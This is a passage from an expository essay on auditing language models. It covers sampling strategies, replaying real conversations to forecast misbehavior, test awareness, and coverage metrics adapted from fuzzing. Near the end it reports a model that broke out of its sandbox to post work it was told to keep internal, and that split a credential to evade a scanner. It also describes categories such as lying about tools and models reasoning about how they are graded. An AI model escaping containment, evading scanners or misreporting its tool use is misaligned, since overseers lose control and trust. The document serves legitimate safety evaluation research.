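3. Rollout: an auditor model plays out each scenario with the target, usually over several turns.
4. Judgment: a judge model scores how strongly each transcript shows the behavior.

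Bloom is designed for targeted search, so it could have tested for the goblin habit only after someone had described it. An auditor could still use its ideation stage for untargeted sampling by asking for scenarios that cover different kinds of use. The auditor would then need to ask the judge a more open question than whether one particular behavior is present.

Fuzzing research offers some support for machine-written seeds. Lyu and colleagues trained a model on files that had caused crashes or reached new paths, then used it to generate more files of the same kind. Across 12 applications, the generated files led to more than twice as many distinct crashes as the best existing selection method. Lyu and colleagues point out that many of the useful files were corrupted in ways that are hard to find on the internet. However, their model learned from inputs that had already worked, and a language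 model asked to invent test scenarios has no such examples unless the auditor supplies them.

### Why model-written prompts cluster

A language model asked a thousand times for a test scenario will keep returning to the same ideas. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) traces part of this repetition to the human ratings used in training, because people tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even when an unusual answer is just as good.

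To see the effect, let π₀(y) be the probability that the model wrote text y before this stage of training. Suppose that the reward for y is its true quality plus α·log π₀(y), so that typical text scores higher. Training usually also penalizes the model for moving away from π₀, with some strength β. Among texts of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

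If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so a scenario that was ten times as likely as another before training becomes a hundred times as likely afterwards, even though it is no better.

Changing the auditor model may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Models from different companies may well favor the same test scenarios too, though that is an inference from a different task.

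Suppose an auditor model writes 1,000 scenarios. Half the time it picks one of ten common scenarios, and otherwise it picks evenly among 10,000 less obvious ones. On average, it will produce about 500 different scenarios. Each of the 10,000 has a 4.9% chance of appearing, compared with 9.5% if the model picked only from the less obvious ones. The repetition wastes about half the samples, which is tolerable. Scenarios the model cannot produce are a more serious problem, because drawing more samples will never find them.

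Verbalized sampling is one remedy with measured results. The auditor asks the model for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability, instead of a single answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this on poems, stories and jokes, and found that the output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with direct prompting. They didn't test whether it helps an auditor find more faults, and the method is limited to ideas the model can already generate.

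Going beyond those ideas requires a source of variety outside the model. An auditor could draw a topic, a language and a system prompt at random from separate lists, and ask the model only to write a plausible message that fits all three. Lists of 200 topics, 20 languages and ten system prompts give 40,000 combinations, and the model's preferences don't affect which ones are drawn. However, some combinations will be implausible, and anything left off the lists will also be missing from the prompts. Real user conversations are another outside source. They also sound natural, whereas model-written scenarios can seem contrived, and a target model may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

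### Near-empty prompts

A prompt that leaves the subject to the model, such as "Write about anything you like," is the counterpart of an empty seed. An auditor with enough control over the input can go further by supplying only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes both the user's message and the reply.

Open-ended prompts can reveal tendencies that a model would have little occasion to show in response to a specific request, such as a question about tax law. In 2025, Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with little instruction beyond an open invitation. Nearly all the conversations turned to the nature of consciousness, and many went on to spiritual themes and effusive gratitude.

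The fuzzing results suggest what to expect from this approach. In the later study by Herrera and colleagues, the nearly empty seeds reached about half as much code on average as the other sets and missed the most bugs. But they found 21 of their 41 bugs at least as fast as any other set. One was an endless loop in the image library libtiff, which the nearly empty seed found in 11 of 30 trials. The full corpus never found it, and no reduced set found it more than once. Herrera and colleagues suspect that mutating real images broke the structure the bug depends on, whereas the fuzzer could build a faulty version of that structure from scratch when it started from the nearly empty seed.

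Some of these seeds contained a little data. In the 2019 study, Herrera and colleagues found that a truly empty file led to very poor results, most clearly on SoX, because the fuzzer couldn't get past the program's format checks. So they made tiny files with just enough structure to pass.

For a language model, that minimal structure could be a system prompt. A near-empty message under the default prompt would show behavior A about as often as any other message, since A appears whatever the topic. It would seldom elicit B, because a model left to pick a subject also tends to choose some subjects over others. But sending the same message under each of ChatGPT's personalities would probably have made the goblins easy to notice under "Nerdy", since no user's question could have explained them.

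### Dividing the budget

User prompts are the best default for an auditor who can get them. They are realistic, they don't depend on anyone's imagination, and only they allow an estimate of how often users encounter a behavior. If the collection is very large, sampling at random is safer than using an elaborate method to reduce it. Removing exact duplicates is harmless when exploring, but the auditor should keep them when estimating rates because they reflect how often users ask the same thing.

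Handwritten situations make more sense for contexts that users don't supply, such as unusual system prompts, and for rare situations where a fault would do great harm. A model can easily write enough situations to cover a long list of topics and languages, preferably a list that the model did not write. An auditor outside the company may have no user prompts and will have to rely more on both kinds. A small separate sample should use near-empty prompts. Herrera and colleagues similarly recommend a separate run with the empty seed to catch shallow bugs quickly, but advise against using that seed in large-scale fuzzing.

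Trying several sources need not greatly reduce the chance of finding behaviors that user prompts trigger. If the auditor in the running example moves 10,000 of the 100,000 samples from user prompts to other sources, the chance of seeing B in the remaining user prompts falls from 92% to 89%. The chance of finding C is no longer zero, provided that a person or model writes a prompt containing its trigger.

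## Replaying real conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer has no user conversations with it to sample, but usually has many with the model it will replace. In a deployment simulation, the developer cuts one of those older conversations right after a user message and has the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI on the reasoning models of the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, includes the method among the company's current checks.

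### How the simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the developer's list.
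4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, then freezes the instructions that a judge model uses to grade each one. The share of replies the judge flags is the forecast of how often the misbehavior will occur after release.
5. After release, the same judge grades real conversations with the new model. The developer compares the rates with the forecasts and checks whether the audit missed anything.

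Everything after the cut must be discarded, because the user was responding to the original reply, which the simulation replaces. The simulation therefore normally covers a single reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 came from each of the three earlier releases. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, using GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. Eleven categories concern harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

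### Prompts that had already caused failures

OpenAI already had another way to compare models before release, using "challenging prompts", messages from real use that had made a model misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, all nine of them kinds of harmful content.

Nine categories and three new releases gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts got it right in seven (54%). In the other 14 cases, the rates moved less. The simulation was right in eight of these and the challenging prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance.

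Extremism accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they showed no change between releases. The real rate stayed below 5 per 100,000 replies, but it rose about eighteenfold, fell by more than half and then rose more than fivefold. Without extremism, the simulation would score nine out of ten and the challenging prompts seven. That still favors the simulation, but on very few cases.

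Challenging prompts don't directly measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, since a model that fails on 9% of them fails far less often there. For each category, Williams and colleagues used three earlier releases to fit a line relating the two failure rates (on logarithmic scales), then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate in ordinary use. The simulation predicted this rate better than the line did in six of the nine categories. For help with non-violent crimes, the simulation predicted 12.0 cases per 100,000 replies and the line predicted 0.7, while the actual rate was 11.4.

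This second result deserves less weight. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests before seeing the outcomes, and the simulation was initially ahead in eight categories. They then found an error in the estimates from the challenging prompts, and correcting it reduced that number to six. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the result as confirmatory. The simulation was also compared with a weak alternative, a line fitted to three points.

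### Last release's rates

The simplest forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would also beat this forecast, but they found no overall gain (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

The average depends on how the test penalizes errors. If a forecast is p and the observed rate is θ, the penalty per reply is

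−[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p equals θ. For rare events, −ln(1 − p) is about p, so the penalty is about p − θ ln p. If q is the last release's rate, the simulation's penalty minus that of the simple forecast is therefore about

p − q + θ ln(q/p)

A positive result means the simulation did worse. An error by a given factor adds a larger penalty in a common category than in a rare one, because the penalty is proportional to θ. The table shows five categories, with every figure per 100,000 replies.

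| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
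| Sum over all 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

The result depends on a few categories. Excluding fabricated facts, where the model states something it had marked as untrue in its reasoning, would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have made it lose by much more.

Compared with assuming no change, the simulation did best where rates changed. Judged by the ratio of forecast to observed rate, it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This is expected, since assuming no change works well when little changes. But nobody knows beforehand which categories will change. The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two releases, and a developer who relied on the old rate would have had no warning.

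The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous release's rate was a closer prediction, too low by a factor of about three.

### Old prompts or an unrealistic setup

Most forecasts were much closer than that. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The large errors could have come from outdated conversations or from differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues found a way to separate these two sources of error.

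Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the prompts were then exactly right, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the setup. Comparing those replays with GPT-5.4's replays of GPT-5.2 conversations showed the effect of the older prompts alone. The setup caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this.

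For an auditor choosing prompts, conversations with the previous model seem to be an adequate substitute for current ones. The most recent conversations may be better still, because rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week for a single model than they typically did between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those weeks.

### Finding a behavior that nobody had listed

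The prompts were untargeted, but the judge checked for 20 specific categories that somebody had already described, so the forecasts cover only those. To discover an unknown behavior, a developer has to rely on the audit in the third step, and the evidence for the audit is much thinner.

The evidence consists of one behavior, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, and their automated audit identified the behavior, so they conclude that the audit would have caught it before launch. They call this limited evidence because it rests on a single, relatively common behavior. They also already knew about the behavior when they ran the simulation. Still, the result shows that a replay can reveal a behavior absent from the original conversations, because the new model writes the reply.

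For GPT-5.4, they audited the real conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehavior. The strength of that result depends on the sample size and on an assumption about the audit:

1. Assume that the audit always notices a behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample.
2. Assume that there are at most ten new behaviors, and accept a 5% chance of missing any of them. That allows a 0.5% chance for each.
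3. A behavior that should appear 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.
4. Twenty appearances in 700,000 conversations is a rate of about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000.

If the assumptions hold, a clean audit therefore rules out new misbehavior above that rate. In the running example, A would appear about 700 times in such a sample and B about 17 times. B's rate is just below the threshold, but B would still have a 98% chance of appearing at least ten times. The first assumption is the weak point, because an audit that caught one common behavior may well miss a subtle one that appears ten times among 700,000 conversations.

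The goblins were spreading through ChatGPT during the same months, yet OpenAI names calculator hacking as the only new misalignment in this traffic. These findings are consistent because the audit looked only for misalignment, and a goblin in a metaphor hardly counts. A simulated release of GPT-5.1 would presumably have produced plenty of goblins, but the audit would have had to look for more than misalignment to find them.

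An unrealistic setup can also hide a new behavior. At the simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000, finding ten examples of calculator hacking takes about 590,000 replies, compared with about 28,000 at the real rate. If the behavior had first appeared in GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.1, the simulation could easily have missed it. No user responds to a replayed reply, so the auditor also loses the clues that users' reactions provide in real conversations.

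### Can the model tell that it is a test?

According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment evaluation results. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations, replays and traditional tests, all with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from real use or from an evaluation. Other judges searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

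| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model deceives or sabotages to pursue its own aims, and tests for reward hacking check whether it games its score. The judges also identified nearly all of the ordinary math and coding tests. The cues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations they mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

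The replays look almost exactly like real use, which is a considerable advantage over invented scenarios. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a real pre-release simulation, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the experiment did not test whether the new model would notice the change in style.

### Agents that use tools

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one session, each depending on files and services that have changed since. The new model will also run commands that the old one didn't, so the records contain no results for them. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is supposed to predict.

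Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the results of the commands, much as Petri's auditor does. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. They gave a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same session and had it pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

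When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. The method then predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories. But the sample included only sessions for which the full state of the code was available, and a stronger judge might still tell the replays from the real sessions.

### Failures outside the sample

Some failures are too rare for a replay to find reliably. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI estimates that its experiments could not measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as several estimators for rare events do, might make rarer behaviors measurable.

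Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business customers, developers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Most of these exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but no sample of this kind, however large, would reveal a fault that appears only when a user attaches a file. The same is true of behavior C.

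Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a model, which could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved an Erdős conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, employees saw it do things that existing evaluations had not caught.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, but the contest rules called for a submission on GitHub. A sandbox cut it off from outside systems, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, found one, and submitted its work publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so it split the credential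 into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

A replay that generates one reply would probably have missed both cases, because each took a long series of attempts and individual steps could look harmless. The records of earlier models would not have helped much either, because those models stopped when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI does not say whether the evaluations that missed these failures included a deployment simulation, so the episode does not directly test the method.

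OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also added a monitor that follows entire sessions and can pause them. To check the monitor, OpenAI used targeted search, putting the model back in a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

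### Public conversations for outside auditors

An outside auditor can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, but some real conversations are public. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations at random and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. They then compared the rates of 19 categories of misbehavior in these replies with the rates in real use.

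About 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. On three of these models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also identified which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in WildChat conversations about as often as in real use, even though those conversations were at least a year and a half older than the model. This is the best evidence that an outsider could discover a new model's peculiarities with old public prompts. But calculator hacking is one of the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, and the errors across those six were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains little that resembles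 agents' work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Access to OpenAI's safety systems may matter more. Sheahan and Carroll's replies came through the same systems that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, which an outsider may not be able to reproduce. Since differences in the setup caused the largest errors in the private simulations, an independent auditor should probably expect worse forecasts than theirs.

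Sheahan and Carroll also collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of categories, and ranked the models by the share of replies flagged. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, which tests models in invented, often high-stakes situations. The two rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973 and the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

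One explanation is that models with more everyday lapses also tend to behave more dangerously, so a sample of ordinary chats is some evidence of how a model acts when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. In that case, neither ranking is much evidence about rare and serious failures. They don't know which explanation is right. Another OpenAI model, o3, gave nearly the same ranking when used as the judge, but both judges may still favor OpenAI's models. Two methods can also rank models identically without finding the same faults, so the agreement is no reason for an auditor to drop either method.

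In some respects, better access would help outsiders more than better public data, and a little access is now available. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week arrangement that begins in December 2026. Transluce staff will be able to read raw reasoning from a handful of models, along with many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The published terms don't mention user conversations, and they bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI has not released.

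## Measuring how much has been covered

The number of conversations an auditor replays or writes doesn't show which parts of the behavior space those conversations have reached. Software testers look for gaps by recording which parts of a program their tests have run. Most modern fuzzers rely on this measure, although testers still dispute how well it predicts the faults they will find. It is not obvious what an equivalent measure for a language model should count.

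### What fuzzers count

A program might open a picture, load its thumbnail if it has one, and then display both. Testing it on one picture with a thumbnail runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, requires both outcomes of the "if", so the tester also needs a picture without a thumbnail, which might crash the display step. Many fuzzers record these choices by tracking edges, the direct steps from one block of code to the next.

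Some bugs appear only when a branch runs many times, for example when a picture has more thumbnails than the program has room for. Fuzzers therefore count how often each branch runs. AFL keeps an input if it takes a new branch or takes a known one sufficiently more often (Böhme and Falk, *Fuzzing*, 2020). LibFuzzer, a fuzzer from Google, treats a known branch with a different count as a new "feature" and keeps any input that produces one.

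Keeping these inputs lets a fuzzer solve a hard problem in small steps. In the toy program that crashes on "hello", each correct letter makes the program run new code. A fuzzer that keeps every such input and changes only the next letter needs at most 26 guesses per letter, or 130 in all, instead of nearly 12 million.

Discovery still slows down as fuzzing continues. Böhme and Falk analyzed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs. They found that twice as many machines would reach the same code in half the time, but that within a fixed time, each doubling of machines would add only about as many new edges as the previous doubling. The same was true of new vulnerabilities. When coverage stops rising, it may only mean that the next discovery requires much more computation.

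### Coverage and faults in ordinary software

A test can't find a bug in code that it never runs, so low coverage is a bad sign. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined whether high coverage indicates that tests are good at finding bugs. They took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and randomly sampled the developers' own tests to make 31,000 suites of between three and 3,000 tests each. To measure each suite's effectiveness, they made thousands of small changes to the programs, such as reversing a condition, and counted how many of these artificial faults the suite caught.

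Across test suites of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and faults caught was about 0.8 or higher in every program. A rank correlation of 1 means both measures put the suites in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. But larger suites tend to run more code and catch more faults, and among suites of the same size the correlation was always lower. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, and from 0.85 to almost zero for the date library Joda Time. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted faults caught no better than counting statements did.

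In one database program, test suites with higher coverage caught a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran. Coverage measures only whether code ran, so it can't reveal a weak oracle, which is a check that misses wrong output.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) object to comparing random test suites of a fixed size because developers don't write tests that way. They also note in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* that size and coverage rise together, so holding size fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection.

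They found another problem in studies that ask whether a suite catches one particular fault. If a share p of the suites catch it and coverage follows a bell curve, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation can't exceed

e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the value that a share p of a standard bell curve lies above. The maximum is 0.80 when half the suites catch the fault and only 0.58 when 90% do, so even a perfect relationship can look moderate. This limit doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted thousands of faults at once and used a different correlation.

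Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults. For each fault, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it ran code that the tests already kept had not. On average, the resulting sets were more likely to catch the fault than the same number of tests picked at random. But once a set had covered all the code it could, coverage gave no reason to add another test, and it was better to choose further tests by the artificial faults they caught.

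Researchers also use coverage to decide which of two fuzzers is better. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) tested ten fuzzers for 23 hours on 24 programs. Coverage and bugs found were very strongly correlated, but the two measures did not agree strongly on which fuzzer was best. For example, suppose four fuzzers reach 2,000, 6,000, 10,000 and 10,200 branches and find one, five, ten and eight bugs, respectively. The correlation is 0.97, but the fuzzer with the most coverage comes second in bugs. Bug counts are also noisy, so some disagreement would appear even if coverage were an excellent predictor of a fuzzer's ability to find bugs.

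These findings are compatible. Coverage and bugs found both rise as testing goes on, and choosing tests for coverage beats choosing the same number at random. But a small difference in coverage is weak evidence that one set of tests is better than another, and high coverage doesn't mean that few faults remain. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also reports that, for code written by language models, even high coverage did not guarantee that the tests would trigger or detect a fault.

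### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is almost useless for a language model, because nearly the same code runs for every prompt while the numbers passing through it change. A neural network computes these numbers in small units called neurons. In 2017, a testing tool called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Later versions divide each neuron's usual output range into sections and count the sections reached, or count the neurons whose output goes outside the range seen in training, which is known as boundary coverage.

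*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites several critical studies, some of which found that these measures are weak indicators of a model's quality. It also tests seven of the measures on older language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. One problem was that some scores reached their maximum too easily. At the lowest threshold, 5,000 ordinary inputs activated practically every neuron in BERT, leaving almost nothing more to cover.

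The main experiment tested whether failures raise coverage more than other new inputs do. The researchers started with 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered inputs that the model still got right or 5,000 that it now got wrong. In one question, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" left the answer correct, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. In the family of models that includes Llama-2, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the altered inputs the model got right and 22.1 points with those it got wrong. Averaged over all measures and models, the failures raised coverage by only about 0.3 points more than the altered inputs the model got right.

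The measures were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared a varied set of inputs with sets made by altering a few inputs many times. On classification tasks, the measures ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 comparisons.

Coverage also helped somewhat as a guide for fuzzing. Out of 10,000 randomly altered inputs, 1,589 made the models fail. A fuzzer that kept inputs when they raised basic neuron coverage produced 1,604 failures, and one that combined three measures produced 2,045. The combined measures thus produced 29% more failures per input than random alteration, so they find more failures for the same compute only if they add less than 29% to the compute each input needs. All the failures were of one familiar kind, wrong answers after small edits, so the count doesn't show whether guidance revealed more kinds of failure.

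The choice of measure may matter little. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven measures on image classifiers, using three ways of picking seeds and four sets of images. Searches guided by different measures mostly reached similar coverage, and the failures they found were about equally useful for retraining.

On one set of images, a search guided by each image's distance from the center of its class in the network's internal representation found failures that covered 79.8% of the sections of the neurons' ranges. A search guided by coverage of those sections reached 75.8%. The simpler distance measure was also about 25 times as fast on average. But every search in the comparison used some measure of coverage, so the results don't show how much any of these measures improves on searching without one.

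The method for picking seeds had a larger effect on how widely the fuzzer searched. One established strategy, which favors recently added images, found failures starting from an average of only 7% of the available images. Limiting how often the fuzzer could alter any one image and its descendants raised this to 78%.

One result for language models appears stronger. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found significant differences in neuron coverage between normal queries and jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A classifier using neuron activity told the two apart with 93.6% accuracy. However, many jailbreaks look unlike normal questions, so the difference may partly reflect unusual text. Ren and colleagues controlled for this with harmless edits, and most of the difference in their experiment disappeared.

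### What to count in a language model

The simplest checklist for samples is a table with topics as rows and tasks, such as explaining or translating, as columns. A judge model assigns each prompt to a cell, and the score is the share of cells that contain at least one prompt. A full score means the auditor has tried every listed task on every listed topic. The score does not account for topics missing from the table, and one prompt is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves in a cell.

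A random draw of 100,000 prompts from the 40,000 combinations of topic, language and system prompt described earlier will reach about 92% of the combinations. If a behavior appears in only one combination, and in a tenth of the replies there, the chance of seeing it is 22%. Spreading the prompts evenly, with two or three per combination, raises coverage to 100% but raises the chance of seeing the behavior only to 23%.

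The list can also come from a written specification. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) describes a way to check whether a set of tests covers each requirement in a prompt. It measures how surprising a test is to a language model, then increases the model's attention to one requirement and measures again. If the surprise falls, the test counts as covering that requirement. An auditor might use this to find instructions in a system prompt that the tests miss, but it can't reveal gaps outside the written requirements.

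Auditors can measure coverage without a handwritten list by clustering embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a series of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then divides a large reference collection, such as a million user prompts, into a chosen number of clusters. The score is the share of clusters that contain at least one of the auditor's samples. A full score means the samples include something similar to every sizable group in the collection.

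The clusters have to come from a separate collection, because if the algorithm forms them from the samples, every cluster contains a sample and the score is always 100%. Even with a good reference collection, a rare topic can disappear into a larger cluster, as B's topic did in the earlier sorting example. The number of clusters is also arbitrary, and using more of them usually lowers the score even though the samples haven't changed.

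Internal features are closer to what fuzzers measure. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Some of these features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as a language or a subject. If g_i(x) is how strongly feature i is active on sample x, and δ is a threshold, the coverage is

(number of features with g_i(x) > δ for at least one x) / (number of features)

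A full score means every listed feature has been active at least once. *Less is Enough* (2026) applies this measure to the features relevant to a task and offers a proof that the measure is exact, while clusters of embeddings only approximate coverage. But the proof defines coverage in terms of features, so it is not evidence that features predict failures better than clusters do.

Feature coverage can be too easy or impossible to complete. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), several lists of features for a model's first layer were more than 99% covered after roughly 8,000 to 16,000 prompts. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, partly because some features are very rare or may never activate. There may also be no feature for the behavior an auditor needs to find. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), an autoencoder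 can't reliably recover a concept that was absent or extremely rare in its training data.

A new behavior can also be a new combination of familiar features. If the samples already include a fairy tale and some programming advice, the features for goblins and for programming have probably both been active. A goblin in a programming answer would then add nothing to the score. Counting pairs of features that are active together would detect it, but 16,000 features form about 128 million pairs, and most of the new pairs would be harmless.

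An auditor can have a judge sort the replies by what the model did, such as refusing, apologizing or flattering the user, without looking inside the model. If the judge uses a fixed list, a full score means only that the replies include every kind of behavior somebody thought to list. If the judge can add new kinds as it reads, the auditor can count the kinds found but can't calculate the percentage covered, because the total is unknown. The auditor would have to estimate what is left from the replies already sampled, for example by estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that the next reply shows a new kind.

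The count also depends on how finely the judge divides the replies, and a grouping can be too fine and too coarse at once. Klees and colleagues also grouped crashes by stack hash, a code for the chain of function calls that led to the crash. A single bug could produce dozens of groups, yet about 16% of the groups for one bug also contained crashes from another. In five cases, a bug's only crash shared a group with a different bug's crashes, so keeping one crash per group could have missed that bug.

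### Inputs and outputs

Topics and tasks usually describe the prompts, and kinds of output describe the replies. Embeddings and internal features can describe either, depending on which text the auditor feeds in. Separate scores for inputs and outputs are useful because the two can differ widely. For example, a thousand varied prompts might all get the same refusal, and one open-ended prompt might produce many kinds of reply.

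In the running example, covering more topics helps the auditor find behavior B but not behavior A. To find A, the auditor needs a measure of outputs that separates the faulty replies from normal ones, and not every clustering does that.

Suppose a reference collection contains 16 replies, covering four topics in four styles. The topics are cooking, taxes, travel and programming. Each topic has a plain reply, a flattering one, an apologetic one and one that mentions goblins throughout. Two embedding models each place the replies on a grid, with topics along one axis and styles along the other. The first model puts neighboring topics ten units apart and neighboring styles one unit apart, and the second does the reverse. An algorithm that sorts the replies into four clusters, keeping those in each cluster as close together as possible, will produce one cluster per topic with the first model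 and one per style with the second.

An auditor who samples four replies could get any of these scores:

| Sampled replies | Clusters with the first model | Clusters with the second model | Combinations of topic and style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain reply on each topic | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 16 |
| Programming replies in each style | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 16 |
| A different style on each topic | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 16 |

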